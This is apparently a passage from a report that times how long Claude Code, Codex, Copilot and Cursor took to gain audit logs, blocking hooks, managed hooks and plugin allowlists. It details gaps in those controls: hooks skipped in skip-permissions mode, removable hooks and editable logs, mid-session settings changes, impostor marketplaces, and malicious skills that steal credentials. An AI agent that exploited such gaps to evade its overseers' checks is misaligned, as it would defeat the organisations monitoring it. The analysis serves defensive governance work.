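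Companies waited much longer for Anthropic to keep the record itself. Anthropic's *Claude Code and new admin controls for business plans* (2025) introduced the Compliance API, an interface for retrieving usage data and customer content, on 20 August 2025. The same announcement added Claude Code to business plans, but the interface did not return transcripts of Claude Code sessions until 11 August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). This was 356 days after the announcement and 533 days after Claude Code's first preview. Anthropic wrote in *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* that the addition "closes a gap".

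A transcript contains the user's prompts, the model's replies, and the tool calls with their results. An investigator could read the developer's instruction and the command that deleted the file, although long tool inputs and results are cut to 10,000 bytes unless the investigator asks for more. Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ* warns that a transcript does not show what happened on the device. Anthropic collects the transcripts as requests reach its servers, and it leaves out sessions that run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud and sessions paid for with an API key. For customers who use an API key, the lag has passed eighteen months and is still growing.

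Cowork is Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, built on the same technology as Claude Code. Anthropic released the first preview on 12 January 2026 to individual subscribers on the Max plan, and Enterprise plans included it by 12 February, according to the company's release notes. Anthropic turned it on by default for organisations. But its activity did not appear in audit logs, the Compliance API or data exports, according to Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* (2026), a help page archived on 27 March. Anthropic told customers who needed audit trails not to enable Cowork for regulated work.

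The gap probably dates from launch. Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork* had already quoted Anthropic's warning in February to explain why the university had kept Cowork off for everyone. It called the missing audit coverage "the most critical concern". It suggested alternatives, including Claude Code, which it described as "Covered by enterprise audit infrastructure". At that time, the Compliance API returned no Claude Code transcripts. The university may have meant sign-ins and administrative events, but a reader could easily have thought the phrase included the agent's actions.

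Cowork left preview on 9 April 2026 with the logging gap still open. Anthropic added transcripts of cloud sessions to the Compliance API on 3 August and of sessions on users' computers on 11 August, and both left beta on 26 August. Anthropic's current help page, *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, no longer has the warning. It confirms that the Compliance API covers Cowork but does not say whether the ordinary audit log now does too. Anthropic's *Access audit logs* says that exports omit the titles and content of chats and projects, so that log would reveal little about a deleted file anyway.

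| Agent and its date | Record and its date | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot cloud agent, preview, 19 May 2025 | Agent events in the audit log, preview, 28 October 2025 | 162 |
| Copilot cloud agent, as above | Streamed prompts and tool calls, preview, 2 July 2026 | 409 |
| Copilot agent mode in VS Code, 3 April 2025 | Streamed prompts and tool calls, as above | 455 |
| Codex cloud agent, 12 to 18 May 2025 | Codex usage logs, 11 December 2025 | 207 to 213 |
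| Claude Code, preview, 24 February 2025 | Telemetry, by 2 June 2025 | At most 98 |
| Claude Code, as above | Shell command details in telemetry, 3 July 2025 | 129 |
| Claude Code on business plans, 20 August 2025 | Transcripts in the Compliance API, beta, 11 August 2026 | 356 |
| Cowork on Enterprise plans, 16 January to 12 February 2026 | Transcripts of sessions on users' computers, beta, 11 August 2026 | 180 to 207 |
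| Cowork on web and mobile, 7 July 2026 | Transcripts of cloud sessions, beta, 3 August 2026 | At most 27 |

The 27-day gap for Cowork's cloud sessions is an upper limit because the rollout began with individual subscribers, and Enterprise customers probably got access later. Anthropic already stored those sessions on its own servers, which may have helped it provide transcripts quickly. But Cowork kept the conversation history for laptop sessions on the user's computer.

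### How Elastic built its own record

Elastic, a company that sells search and security software, gave hundreds of its developers Cursor and then realised it had "no record" of what Cursor actually did. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes the company's solution, a script of about 280 lines that runs through Cursor's hooks. For each action, the script writes a line to a file on the developer's machine, and the company's monitoring software sends the line to a central database. Elastic tested the script on one laptop for six weeks, then rolled it out across the company in May 2026. In the first two months, the script recorded more than 13 million events from over 1,100 machines and nearly 900 people.

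The script records shell commands, the paths of files that the agent reads or edits, and calls to MCP servers, along with the user, the machine and the time. Elastic found that the agents read files about four times as often as they ran shell commands. It also found more than 300 MCP servers in use, 86 per cent of which were used by only one or two people. Previously, the company's list of MCP servers included only those that people remembered to mention.

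Elastic chose to approve every action, although it could have used the same hooks to stop dangerous commands. Cursor pauses some actions until the hook replies, and Elastic's script replies "allow" before it writes to the log, so a logging fault cannot delay a developer's work. Elastic wanted to see what agents did without interrupting anyone, reasoning that "An agent rollout that slows developers down gets uninstalled." It may add blocking for particular actions later.

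Elastic also decided not to log file contents, prompts or the model's responses. This made it easier to explain to its engineers that nobody would be reading their code or conversations. However, each log entry includes a raw copy of the data that Cursor passes to the hook, and when the agent changes a file, that data includes the edits. Elastic's rule therefore holds only if the script removes the edits.

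With this record, an investigator could find the command that deleted `refunds.csv` and see that the agent had run it. Ordinary security software on the laptop could not distinguish the agent's commands from the developer's, because both run under the developer's account. But without the prompt, the investigator couldn't tell whether the developer had asked for the deletion.

The record is also fairly easy to avoid or lose. A developer with administrator rights can remove the hooks, and on a Mac can edit the log file before the monitoring software sends it. On Linux machines, where Elastic delivers the hooks through Cursor's company console, someone who signs in with a personal Cursor account leaves no record. Early in the rollout, Elastic's deployment tool reported success on machines that were recording nothing, because Cursor loads new hooks only when it restarts. Elastic already had the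 database, monitoring software and security team to solve such problems, but a smaller company might have none of these resources.

### Whether telemetry could replace audit logs

One might argue that the long delays in the vendors' own logs did little harm, because customers could use telemetry instead. The argument is strongest for Claude Code, because a company that exported its telemetry from July 2025 would probably have had the text of the `rm` command 404 days before Anthropic first offered a transcript.

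Cowork's telemetry records whether a setting, a hook or the user allowed an action, according to Anthropic's event reference. Transcripts may not record this, since Anthropic's list of their contents does not include approvals. Claude Code's telemetry comes from the program itself, so it should also cover sessions that run through other companies' clouds, which the Compliance API misses.

The argument is much weaker for Cowork. Anthropic did not extend its telemetry to the files that Cowork reads or modifies until the product became generally available in April 2026, according to Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise*. So during the preview, a company might have had no central record of which files the agent had touched. With the same update, the telemetry also began to record whether each action was approved manually or automatically.

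Organisations could not require Copilot's telemetry until 8 July 2026, when GitHub let administrators choose the collector and decide whether to include content (*Enterprise-managed OpenTelemetry export for VS Code and CLI*, 2026). Before then, each developer had to set up the export on their own machine. The telemetry was therefore poor evidence in a dispute about what a developer did, because it depended on that developer's cooperation.

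The default settings also limit what an investigator would find. For Copilot, every category of captured data is off by default, including the user's identity, according to GitHub's *Monitoring agentic activity in your enterprise*. Current versions of Cowork send nothing until an administrator enters the address of a collector. Even then, they leave out prompts, responses and tool inputs, such as the `rm` command, unless the company turns them on. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* warns that some older versions sent this content, which could include confidential prompts, unless the company had turned it off.

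The need to set up telemetry in advance is a weaker objection, because vendors' own logs can also have to be switched on in advance. The Compliance API's activity feed records who did what, but not the text of conversations. It stores almost no events while a customer has the API switched off, and Anthropic warns that customers cannot recover the missing events later.

A better reason to want both telemetry and an audit log is that the company or its developers control the telemetry, while the vendor holds the log. OpenAI describes its compliance logs as immutable, meaning nobody can change them once they are written. This matters if an investigator suspects an administrator, or if a regulator wants proof that the record is complete. In March 2026, Anthropic told Cowork customers that telemetry does not replace audit logging for compliance, and it still says so. Anthropic has a commercial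 interest in that advice because it offers session transcripts only to Enterprise customers, but Syracuse University's decision to keep Cowork turned off suggests that the need for audit logs is real.

The wait therefore depended on what a company needed the record for. A security team with its own collector could probably see Claude Code's shell commands within 129 days of the first preview. A company that needed Anthropic to keep the transcript waited nearly a year after Claude Code was added to the business plans.

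## When could organisations block an agent's action before it ran?

A blocking hook can stop an agent from deleting a file such as `refunds.csv`, while an audit log can only record the deletion afterwards. Claude Code got hooks in June 2025, four months after its first preview. Codex users waited about eleven months for a hook that could stop a command, and companies waited longer for Codex hooks that developers couldn't switch off.

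### How a hook refuses a command

Suppose an online shop keeps real orders on a database server called `orders-live` and fake ones on `orders-test`. A developer asks Codex to delete the old test orders, but the model picks the wrong server and proposes `psql -h orders-live -c "DELETE FROM orders"`, which would delete every real order.

Codex does not run the command straight away. The proposal triggers an event called `PreToolUse`, and Codex looks for hooks attached to that event. Each hook can have a matcher, a text pattern that selects the tools it applies to. The shop's hook selects Bash, the tool that runs shell commands. Codex starts the shop's program and sends it a structured message with the session's ID, the working folder, the name of the tool and the full command, according to OpenAI's *Hooks*. The program can be very short:

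```python
import json, sys

call = json.load(sys.stdin)
if "orders-live" in call["tool_input"]["command"]:
    print("Live database. Use orders-test.", file=sys.stderr)
    sys.exit(2)
```

The program reads the message and searches the command for the name of the live server. If the name is there, the program prints a reason and exits with code 2, which Codex treats as a refusal. Otherwise it exits normally and Codex continues. Claude Code uses the same exit code and shows the reason to the model, which can then try again on `orders-test`.

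A hook can also return a structured answer that denies the command or allows a changed version, for example with `orders-test` in place of `orders-live`. In Claude Code and Copilot, the hook can be a web address instead of a local program, so a company can keep the checking code on its own server.

A hook can also return "ask", which leaves the decision to the developer. The shop might want this for commands that only read from the live database. Claude Code's hooks have been able to return "ask" since 23 July 2025, about three weeks after hooks appeared. According to GitHub, Copilot's cloud agent treats "ask" as a refusal because nobody is there to answer. Codex recognises "ask" but doesn't support it, so it reports an error and continues with the call. If a company copied a script from Claude Code to Codex, commands it meant to send for approval could therefore run without it, unless Codex's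 own approval settings stopped them.

### Instructions, rules and programs

The shop could instead write "never touch `orders-live`" in `CLAUDE.md`, a file of standing instructions that Claude Code gives to the model. The model would usually comply. In *Claude Code now supports Hooks* (2025), a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News, one user said that relying on `CLAUDE.md` to make Claude format its code was "a bit hit and miss". Another said they had specified the exact command for running tests, but Claude sometimes ran the test program directly.

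These are anecdotes about the models of mid-2025, and newer models may follow instructions more closely. But a model can still fail to follow an instruction, whereas Claude Code runs a hook whether or not the model follows its instructions. Anthropic calls this "deterministic control" in its guide to hooks. For cases that need judgement, it also offers hooks that use a Claude model to evaluate an action. Claude Code runs these hooks every time too, but the result may differ between two identical commands.

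A fixed program applies its rules consistently but literally. The shop's script would block a harmless search for the text `orders-live` in a configuration file. It would also miss the deletion if the agent wrote the database commands to `cleanup.py` and then ran `python cleanup.py`. OpenAI describes `PreToolUse` as "a guardrail rather than a complete enforcement boundary", because Codex can often do the same work with a different tool.

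Permission rules could already block some actions before hooks existed. One commenter on Hacker News liked that hooks could allow a project's test command while refusing a related command that prepares database changes. Another replied that Claude Code's settings file could already do that. The first agreed, but still wanted a script for more complicated logic. A rule can refuse commands that match a pattern, while a script can also check the time, the current branch of the code or whether a backup finished last night.

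Users could therefore block some actions without hooks. Claude Code had an option for refusing named tools, `--disallowedTools`, from 25 April 2025, 66 days before it had hooks. In Codex, an administrator can forbid every command that begins with `rm` by adding a rule to the managed requirements, without writing a script. The delay in releasing hooks measures how long organisations waited to apply their own logic, but overstates how long they waited to block a simple command.

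### The first blocking hooks

Anthropic released hooks in version 1.0.38 of Claude Code on 30 June 2025, 126 days after the tool's first preview and 39 days after its general availability. Hooks could block actions from the start. On 1 July, a commenter on Hacker News quoted the documentation for exit code 2, which blocks an action.

However, a fault in Claude Code stopped hooks from running when a developer used the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` flag, which lets the agent work without asking for approval. Hooks matter most in this mode because no person is checking the commands. Anthropic fixed the fault on 30 October 2025, but it is unclear when it began, so it may have affected only some versions. If it was there from the beginning, companies waited 248 days from the first preview for a hook that worked in this mode.

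Cursor introduced hooks in beta in version 1.7, in autumn 2025. On 1 July that year, a Cursor user had written on Hacker News that they would love to see the feature in Cursor and were using written rules instead, which worked "some of the time".

OpenAI released hooks for Codex in stages, so the date depends on what a hook must be able to do. The terminal version of Codex came out in April 2025. OpenAI merged the first experimental hook code on 10 March 2026, and it supported only two events, the start of a session and the agent stopping. Neither event occurs immediately before a command runs, so these hooks could not block one. The contributor eternal-openai, who wrote the code, described it as groundwork and kept it as small as possible.

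The first Codex hook that could block a command, `PreToolUse`, came later that month. It arrived in version 0.117.0, according to *Codex CLI PreToolUse & PostToolUse Hooks* (Vaughan, 2026), published on 31 March. The lag from April 2025 is between 314 and 364 days. Using the first mention of hooks as the control's date would understate the lag by up to three weeks.

The March version covered only shell commands. The shop's hook would not have run if the agent had reached `orders-live` through an MCP server, or if Codex had changed files with its file-editing tool. A user reported the file-editing omission on 3 April. According to *Codex CLI Hooks Graduate to Stable* (Vaughan, 2026), version 0.124 had extended hooks to file edits and MCP tools by 23 April. The same version turned hooks on by default. Until then, developers had to enable an experimental setting to use them.

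Hooks became generally available on every Codex plan on 14 May 2026, as announced in OpenAI's *Work with Codex from anywhere* (2026). By then, more than 4 million people were using Codex each week. Codex itself had become generally available 220 days earlier, on 6 October 2025. OpenAI's *Codex is now generally available* (2025) announced environment controls, monitoring and analytics dashboards for administrators. These gave administrators more oversight, but a company still couldn't run its own check before each command.

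Copilot now has blocking hooks in its terminal program and its cloud agent. GitHub also supports a message format that matches the Copilot extension for VS Code, so the editor evidently has hooks too. It is uncertain when these hooks, or those in Google's agents, first appeared, so neither GitHub nor Google can be compared with Anthropic and OpenAI on the timing of this control.

The hook matters more in Copilot's cloud agent than in its terminal program, because the cloud agent has permission to use all its tools from the start and never asks for approval. A hook attached to the approval prompt would therefore have no effect, so GitHub tells customers to make permission decisions for the cloud agent with `preToolUse`, its version of the event in the shop example.

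### What users had asked for

When Anthropic released hooks, it credited a request on Claude Code's public tracker (issue 712). Nobody could have used Claude Code before the February preview, so the release came at most 126 days after the request. A commenter who linked to the request on Hacker News expected hooks to help with "enterprise compliance and oversight of agentic behavior", so at least some of the interest in hooks was about control.

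Codex users had to ask for hooks for longer. On 16 February 2026, "Event Hooks" was the most popular open feature request on the Codex tracker, with 398 votes, according to a list on OpenAI's developer forum, *Codex features are prioritized by votes in GitHub issues tab* (2026). Support for subagents, which are helper agents that the main agent can start, came second with 309, and a way to keep Codex from reading sensitive files came third with 178. OpenAI merged its first hook code 22 days after that count.

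The 398 votes show strong demand for hooks, but not necessarily for blocking. Hooks run a program at a chosen moment, and people want them for many reasons. In July 2025 or later, a developer posted *Request* on Cursor's forum, asking for Claude-style hooks to track which code in a company's repositories came from AI. On 17 April 2026, OpenAI added a hook that runs when Codex is about to ask for approval. The commit entry, reproduced in *Commit Graph*, cites one request for a script that could approve or deny actions by itself and another for things like playing a sound to get the developer's attention.

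The vendors also present hooks as more than a safety feature. OpenAI's May announcement suggested using them to scan prompts for secrets, run validators, log conversations and create memories, but did not mention stopping dangerous commands. Anthropic's *Claude Code power user customization* mentions blocking such commands, but also recommends a hook that approves `npm test` automatically so the developer doesn't have to keep clicking.

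That last use makes hooks an awkward example of a control, because the mechanism that lets a company refuse an action also lets a developer approve one without looking at it. When Anthropic added the `PermissionRequest` hook on 18 November 2025, it described it as a way to "automatically approve or deny" requests. A developer tired of prompts has an obvious reason to write a hook that always approves.

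### Hooks that developers cannot remove

A developer can delete a hook from their own settings file, so organisations also need enforced hooks that developers cannot remove. The vendors released enforced hooks separately from ordinary ones or documented them less clearly.

In Claude Code, organisations may have been able to manage hooks from the day hooks launched, 30 June 2025. An older version of Anthropic's documentation lists "Enterprise managed policy settings" as one of the places for hooks. According to the same page, matchers for tool names applied only to the events before and after a tool runs. Anthropic added matchers for notifications on 11 November 2025, so the page probably predates that change. If so, company-managed hooks arrived between 30 June and about 11 November, 126 to 260 days after Claude Code's first preview.

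On 4 August 2025, Anthropic added a setting called `disableAllHooks`, and it is unclear whether developers could initially use it to turn off their company's managed hooks as well as their own. If so, companies could not depend on managed hooks until later than the documentation suggests. According to Anthropic, Claude Code now runs the same hook events in the terminal, code editors, the desktop app and cloud sessions, so a company can at least attach its checks to the same events in each.

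OpenAI added company-managed hooks to Codex after the general release. *Codex CLI Hooks After GA* (Vaughan, 2026) lists them among the changes OpenAI shipped between 14 and 25 May 2026. They came between 379 and 419 days after Codex's terminal launch. Administrators could already force hooks off for everyone by 23 April, at least three weeks before they could require developers to run one.

To enforce a hook in Codex, an administrator defines it in `requirements.toml` and pins the hooks feature to "on", in case some developers have turned it off. OpenAI delivers these rules but not the program that the hook runs, which the company has to install on each machine with its own device-management software. If a contractor signed in with the company's account on a personal laptop, the laptop would receive the rules but not the program. Products differ in whether they let an action proceed when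 a hook can't run.

To avoid this work, a team might commit a hook to the project's repository so that each developer receives it with the code. However, Codex skips a hook from a repository until the developer has reviewed and trusted it, and skips it again whenever its definition changes. To detect changes, Codex stores a hash, a short fingerprint of the definition. The precaution is sensible because a hook is a program that runs on the developer's computer, and a stranger's repository could contain a harmful one. But a protective hook won't run if a developer ignores the warning at startup. Hooks from the company's managed settings don't need this review.

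Administrators can also use the setting `allow_managed_hooks_only` to make Codex ignore every hook except the company's, including any that developers have written to approve requests automatically. Codex already follows a denial when another hook approves the same request, so the setting is mainly useful for requests that the company's own hooks don't cover. However, it also disables the protective hooks that individual teams have written for their projects.

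In Copilot's terminal program, administrators can install what GitHub calls policy hooks. These load before all other hooks, and a developer can't turn them off with Copilot's `disableAllHooks` setting. On Mac and Linux, the files must belong to the root account, and ordinary accounts must not be able to edit them. On Windows, an administrator can put them in a protected folder or in the system registry. As with Elastic's Cursor hooks, a developer with administrator rights can still remove them.

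GitHub does not support policy hooks in its cloud agent. By default, the agent's only hooks come from a folder in the repository it is working on. Anyone who can change that repository can change or delete the hook, although reviewers may notice. A company with 500 repositories would also have to add the hook to each one and check that it stayed there. The cloud agent has been available since 19 May 2025, so the lag for an enforced hook is more than eighteen months so far.

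Cursor customers could deliver hooks from a company console by May 2026, when Elastic did so for its developers on Linux. Cursor may have offered this option well before then.

Even if a developer can't remove a hook, they may be able to change the settings around it. According to Anthropic, edits to Claude Code's settings files have taken effect immediately, without a restart, since 25 August 2025. A developer, or an agent with permission to edit files, could therefore loosen a project's permission rules mid-session. On 19 February 2026, 178 days later, Anthropic added a hook event called `ConfigChange`, which runs when a settings file changes during a session and can refuse the change. A company that wants to block its own developers' edits with `ConfigChange` has to put the hook in managed settings, because a developer could otherwise remove it first.

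### The delays compared

| Capability and its date | Control and its date | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, preview, 24 February 2025 | First blocking hook, 30 June 2025 | 126 |
| Claude Code, general availability, 22 May 2025 | First blocking hook, as above | 39 |
| Claude Code, preview, as above | Hooks in managed settings, 30 June to about 11 November 2025 (estimated) | 126 to 260 |
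| Immediate changes to Claude Code's settings, 25 August 2025 | `ConfigChange` hook, 19 February 2026 | 178 |
| Codex in the terminal, April 2025 | First blocking hook, experimental, 10 to 31 March 2026 | 314 to 364 |
| Codex, general availability, 6 October 2025 | Hooks, general availability, 14 May 2026 | 220 |
| Codex in the terminal, as above | Company-managed hooks, 14 to 25 May 2026 | 379 to 419 |
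| Copilot cloud agent, preview, 19 May 2025 | Company-enforced hooks, not yet released | More than 560 |

Codex took longer than Claude Code to get a hook that could block an action, whether the count starts from first release or general availability. Its first blocking hook came 253 to 274 days after Anthropic's. The need to invent a design can't explain the delay, because Anthropic had published one in June 2025. Codex uses the same name as Claude Code for the event before a tool runs and the same exit code for a refusal. It also sets variables with "Claude" in their names so that hooks from existing plugins will work.

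## Could organisations limit plugins when marketplaces opened?

A plugin can add both hooks and MCP servers to an agent with one installation. When Anthropic opened Claude Code's plugin system on 9 October 2025, developers could install plugins from any marketplace they added, including one run by a stranger. Within about 90 days, and possibly from the first day, Anthropic let companies set an allowlist of marketplaces. But until April 2026, developers could get around it by using marketplaces they had added earlier.

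### What installing a plugin grants

Suppose a developer installs a plugin called `tidy-code`, which formats code after every edit. The plugin needs only a hook to do this, but plugins can also contain MCP servers, helper agents and skills (written instructions for the model), according to Anthropic's *Create and distribute a plugin marketplace*. If `tidy-code` includes an MCP server, Claude Code starts it automatically when the developer enables the plugin, according to Rubinlake's *Claude Code Plugin Marketplace Trial*.

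The hook and any local MCP server run under the developer's own account. A company rule against reading `.env` applies to actions that the model proposes, but Claude Code runs the hook automatically after each edit. A malicious hook could therefore read the passwords in `.env` and send them to the plugin's author without triggering a permission prompt. A malicious skill has to get the model to act, so the usual permission check applies to whatever the model proposes.

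Plugins have also become more powerful. In 2026, Anthropic let them supply default settings (from 19 February), add programs that the agent can run by name (from 2 April) and start background monitors (from 13 April). A company that approved plugins in 2025 did so before they could do any of these things.

### No list and an empty list

The main restriction is a managed setting called `strictKnownMarketplaces`. It has three possible states:

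| Value of the setting | Marketplaces that developers can add |
|---|---|
| Undefined | Any |
| `[]`, an empty list | None, including Anthropic's own |
| A list of sources | Only those that match an entry |

The first two are easy to confuse but have opposite effects. If an administrator removes the last entry from the list but leaves the brackets, developers can't add any marketplace, whereas deleting the whole line lets them add any they want. The setting is undefined by default, so a company that doesn't know about it has no limit.

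Claude Code compares most marketplace addresses exactly, so an extra slash at the end can make it refuse an approved marketplace. That is inconvenient, but a mismatch in the separate blocklist, `blockedMarketplaces`, is worse because it lets in a marketplace the organisation meant to block. Before version 2.1.232, for example, a blocklist entry for a web address did not stop Claude Code from copying a whole repository from that same address. Until 23 April 2026, entries meant to block an entire host or folder did not work correctly either.

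The allowlist also checks only the marketplace, not the plugins listed there. An approved marketplace can list a plugin whose code is in someone else's repository. It can also list one that a command generates on the developer's machine, unless the company blocks such plugins with another setting. The allowlist is therefore most useful to a company that runs its own marketplace and reviews what goes into it.

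A company could instead allow only Anthropic's official marketplace and rely on Anthropic's review. Anthropic automatically screens every submission and gives an "Anthropic Verified" badge to plugins that pass a stricter human review, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic launches official Claude Code plugin directory on GitHub* (2026). Anthropic also warns that even listed plugins may load unverified third-party software.

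Developers can also load a plugin without a marketplace. Claude Code already had an option to load one from a local folder, and in May 2026 Anthropic added `--plugin-url`, which downloads a plugin for a single session (Anthropic, *Week 19 · May 4–8, 2026*). A managed setting, `disableSideloadFlags`, now rejects these options. It probably came after `--plugin-url`, because PromptArmor's *Complete Settings File Builder for Admins* does not list it among the plugin controls, though this security vendor's catalogue includes details from a version of Claude Code released after 8 May.

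Plugins can also help a company tighten control over what developers add to the agent. PromptArmor's catalogue includes a setting that blocks skills, agents, hooks and MCP servers from developers' own settings and project files, so they can come only from plugins or the company. If the company also uses the allowlist, most additions to the agent would come through marketplaces it has approved.

### When the allowlist appeared

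The `strictKnownMarketplaces` setting first appears in Anthropic's changelog on 5 March 2026, 147 days after plugins opened. That entry adds a way to match marketplaces by folder, so the setting already existed and the lag was at most 147 days.

An undated copy of Anthropic's settings page narrows the range. It describes the allowlist and two other settings that Anthropic released on 9 and 11 December 2025. It omits settings from the 7 January 2026 release, such as the one for choosing the language of Claude's replies. The copy therefore probably dates from between the December and January releases, which reduces the lag to between 0 and about 90 days. The upper limit is approximate because Anthropic may have updated the page some time after the January release.

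The lower limit is zero because no changelog entry announces the allowlist, so it may have arrived with the plugin system. But Anthropic sometimes adds controls without announcing them, so the allowlist could also have arrived unannounced in November or December. For example, the copied page lists six types of marketplace source, none of which matches every marketplace on a host. An option that does so existed by 5 March, but the changelog has no entry for its release.

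Companies had partial controls in the meantime. Anthropic added the MCP allowlist on 17 October, eight days after plugins opened, and the list may have covered the servers inside plugins. By the time the settings page was copied, administrators could also block every plugin's hooks by allowing only the company's own hooks. A company that used both controls could have blocked a plugin's servers and hooks, its most dangerous parts, without an allowlist of marketplaces.

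### Marketplaces that developers had already added

According to the copied page, the allowlist applied to "marketplace additions only". Suppose a developer added a stranger's marketplace in October and the company set up its allowlist in January. The developer could not add another unapproved marketplace, but could still install plugins from the first one and receive updates to them.

Anthropic fixed this on 22 April 2026, 195 days after plugins opened. Claude Code now checks the allowlist and blocklist whenever it installs or updates a plugin or refreshes a marketplace. The gap mattered most to companies that set their allowlist late. If a company could have set it before its developers added any marketplaces, none would have been exempt. Releasing a control late can therefore create a second problem for the vendor to fix.

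The April change may not remove plugins that developers have already installed. Anthropic says Claude Code refuses to install or update plugins from a marketplace that is no longer allowed, but does not mention uninstalling them. If an old plugin keeps running, it will also miss any security fixes.

Anthropic had already changed Claude Code on 26 March, 168 days after plugins opened, so that developers could no longer install or enable plugins blocked by their organisation's policy. The change also hid those plugins from marketplace listings. The wording suggests that developers could previously enable blocked plugins in at least some cases.

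### Pinning a reviewed plugin

A plugin can change after someone has approved it. A security team might review the code of `tidy-code` in November and find nothing wrong, and then the author might add a hook that steals passwords in December. If Claude Code installs the new version automatically, the November review won't protect users from that hook.

On 27 October 2025, Anthropic added support for installing a plugin from a particular branch or tag, but an author can point either one at different code. On 20 January 2026, 103 days after plugins opened, Anthropic let marketplaces pin a plugin to a specific commit. A commit's identifier is computed from its contents, so it always refers to the same code. If the author publishes new code, developers don't receive it through that marketplace until the marketplace's owner changes the plugin's entry.

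A plugin can also have an ordinary version number, and Claude Code normally updates the plugin only when that number changes. This prevents accidental updates, but a malicious author can still trigger an update by changing the number. Since 15 December 2025, users have been able to turn automatic updates on or off for each marketplace.

On 20 March 2026, Anthropic also sped up some updates by making Claude Code re-download plugins that follow a branch or tag each time it loads them. Developers get fixes sooner, but they would also get a malicious change sooner. Pinning a plugin to a fixed version delays security fixes, because whoever pins the plugin has to notice and approve each one.

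### Trust warnings and marketplace names

Claude Code shows a trust warning before it installs a plugin. The warning reached its VS Code extension on 17 January 2026, 100 days after plugins launched in the terminal. But that was five days before Anthropic announced full plugin management in the extension, on 22 January.

On 5 March, Anthropic let companies add their own message to the warning, for example to confirm that they have vetted the plugins in an internal marketplace. A warning is weaker than an allowlist because the developer can still continue. A reassuring message may even make a bad plugin seem safer if it appears beside plugins that nobody at the company has checked.

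One safeguard seems to have weakened. A project's settings file can name marketplaces for everyone on the project. According to the copied settings page, Claude Code asked developers who trusted the project folder whether they wanted its marketplace, and then whether they wanted the plugins. Anthropic's current guide says that Claude Code adds the marketplace once the developer trusts the folder, "with no separate prompt". A company's allowlist still applies, but developers at companies without one now make fewer decisions.

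The gap was longer for folders that a developer adds to a session. Claude Code began reading marketplace settings from these folders on 17 February 2026. On 6 November, 262 days later, Anthropic made it wait for the developer to accept a trust dialog for the added folder itself. Until then, Claude Code could register a marketplace from a folder the developer had not separately agreed to trust.

Marketplace names created another weakness. A developer can have only one marketplace under each name, and adding a second normally replaces the first. Someone could therefore publish a marketplace with the same name as a company's and persuade a developer to add it. An allowlist would block the impostor, but a company that had only supplied its own marketplace had no such protection. On 9 November 2026, 396 days after plugins opened, Anthropic stopped developers from adding a marketplace from another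 source under a name that their company had declared in managed settings. Claude Code now also hides any impostor already present and reinstalls the plugins that the company's marketplace lists.

Anthropic reserves marketplace names such as `anthropic-plugins` for itself and blocks obvious imitations. Before version 2.1.205, Claude Code checked for reserved names only when developers added a marketplace, as it had with the allowlist, so existing marketplaces with reserved names kept working.

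### Copilot, Codex and Cursor

On 25 June 2026, GitHub released a preview of `strictKnownMarketplaces` for VS Code and Copilot's terminal program. Anthropic's setting of the same name had by then existed for more than five months.

Copilot had plugins by May 2026, when companies could first distribute them through managed settings. The lag was therefore at least 25 days, and longer if individual developers could install plugins before May.

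Codex and Cursor also support plugins, but it is unclear when either product first offered them or first let administrators restrict their sources, so the lag can't be measured for either. Companies using Codex can at least restrict hooks and MCP servers through `requirements.toml`, which probably limits the most dangerous parts of a plugin wherever it came from.

### The older marketplace for VS Code extensions

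Code editors had the same problem long before agents did. Microsoft opened VS Code to extensions from a public marketplace in November 2015. An extension is a program that runs with the developer's access, much like a plugin's hook. Microsoft added an allowlist for extensions about nine years later, in version 1.96, released in December 2024.

Microsoft's allowlist gives companies finer control than Anthropic's. A company can approve a publisher, a single extension or specific versions of an extension. If it later blocks an extension, VS Code disables any installed copies. With Anthropic's `strictKnownMarketplaces`, a company approves a whole marketplace and relies on the marketplace's owner to choose the plugins and pin their versions.

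| Capability and its date | Control and its date | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code plugins, 9 October 2025 | Marketplace allowlist, by about 7 January 2026 | 0 to about 90 |
| Claude Code plugins, as above | Pinning to a commit, 20 January 2026 | 103 |
| Claude Code plugins, as above | Allowlist enforced on installs and updates, 22 April 2026 | 195 |
| Claude Code plugins, as above | Protection for company marketplace names, 9 November 2026 | 396 |
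| Marketplaces from added folders, 17 February 2026 | Separate trust dialog required, 6 November 2026 | 262 |
| Copilot plugins, by May 2026 | Marketplace allowlist, preview, 25 June 2026 | At least 25 |
| VS Code extensions, November 2015 | Extension allowlist, December 2024 | About 3,300 |

The comparison suggests that late controls are not unique to AI tools. Anthropic released a basic allowlist far sooner after opening its marketplace than Microsoft had, although its task was easier. By October 2025, Microsoft's allowlist had been public for ten months, and Claude Code already had managed settings that could deliver one. After years of managing editor extensions, companies also had more reason to ask for control over agent plugins.

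### Malicious skills on ClawHub

In early February 2026, the security company Koi Security reported finding 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 it examined (about one in eight) on ClawHub, a public marketplace for the open-source agent OpenClaw. Most belonged to a single campaign. They posed as useful tools and told users to first install another program, which was malware that stole passwords and other data.

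Later that month, OpenClaw's maintainers began scanning skills with VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. ClawHub now blocks skills that the scan identifies as malicious, puts a warning on suspicious ones, and rescans existing skills daily. Users can also report skills. The maintainers acknowledged that scanning would not catch everything, since a skill can do harm through ordinary written instructions that contain no malware.

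OpenClaw is a general-purpose agent, not a coding tool, but Claude Code's plugins can contain skills too. A company that allowed only its own reviewed marketplace would have kept these skills out. Pinning a version would not have helped a user who installed one, because the skills were already malicious when the attackers published them.

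## How did security features enter the Model Context Protocol?

Coding agents from Anthropic, GitHub, OpenAI and Cursor all connect to outside tools through MCP, so a protection missing from MCP is missing from each product unless the vendor adds its own. Anthropic published MCP on 25 November 2024 without a standard way for a server to check who was calling it. The protocol's maintainers added an optional method 121 days later and have changed it in every revision since.

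### The first version

Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2024) describes three things a server can offer an agent: tools, which the model can run; resources, which are data to read; and prompts, which are message templates for users. A database server might offer a tool that runs queries, a resource that lists the tables and a prompt for drafting a weekly sales report.

According to Model Context Protocol (2024), the agent's software starts a local server on the developer's computer and exchanges text with it directly, a method called stdio. It reaches a remote server over HTTP, the protocol web browsers use. Anthropic launched MCP with support for local servers in its desktop app. In *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, the company promised toolkits "soon" for remote servers that a whole organisation could use.

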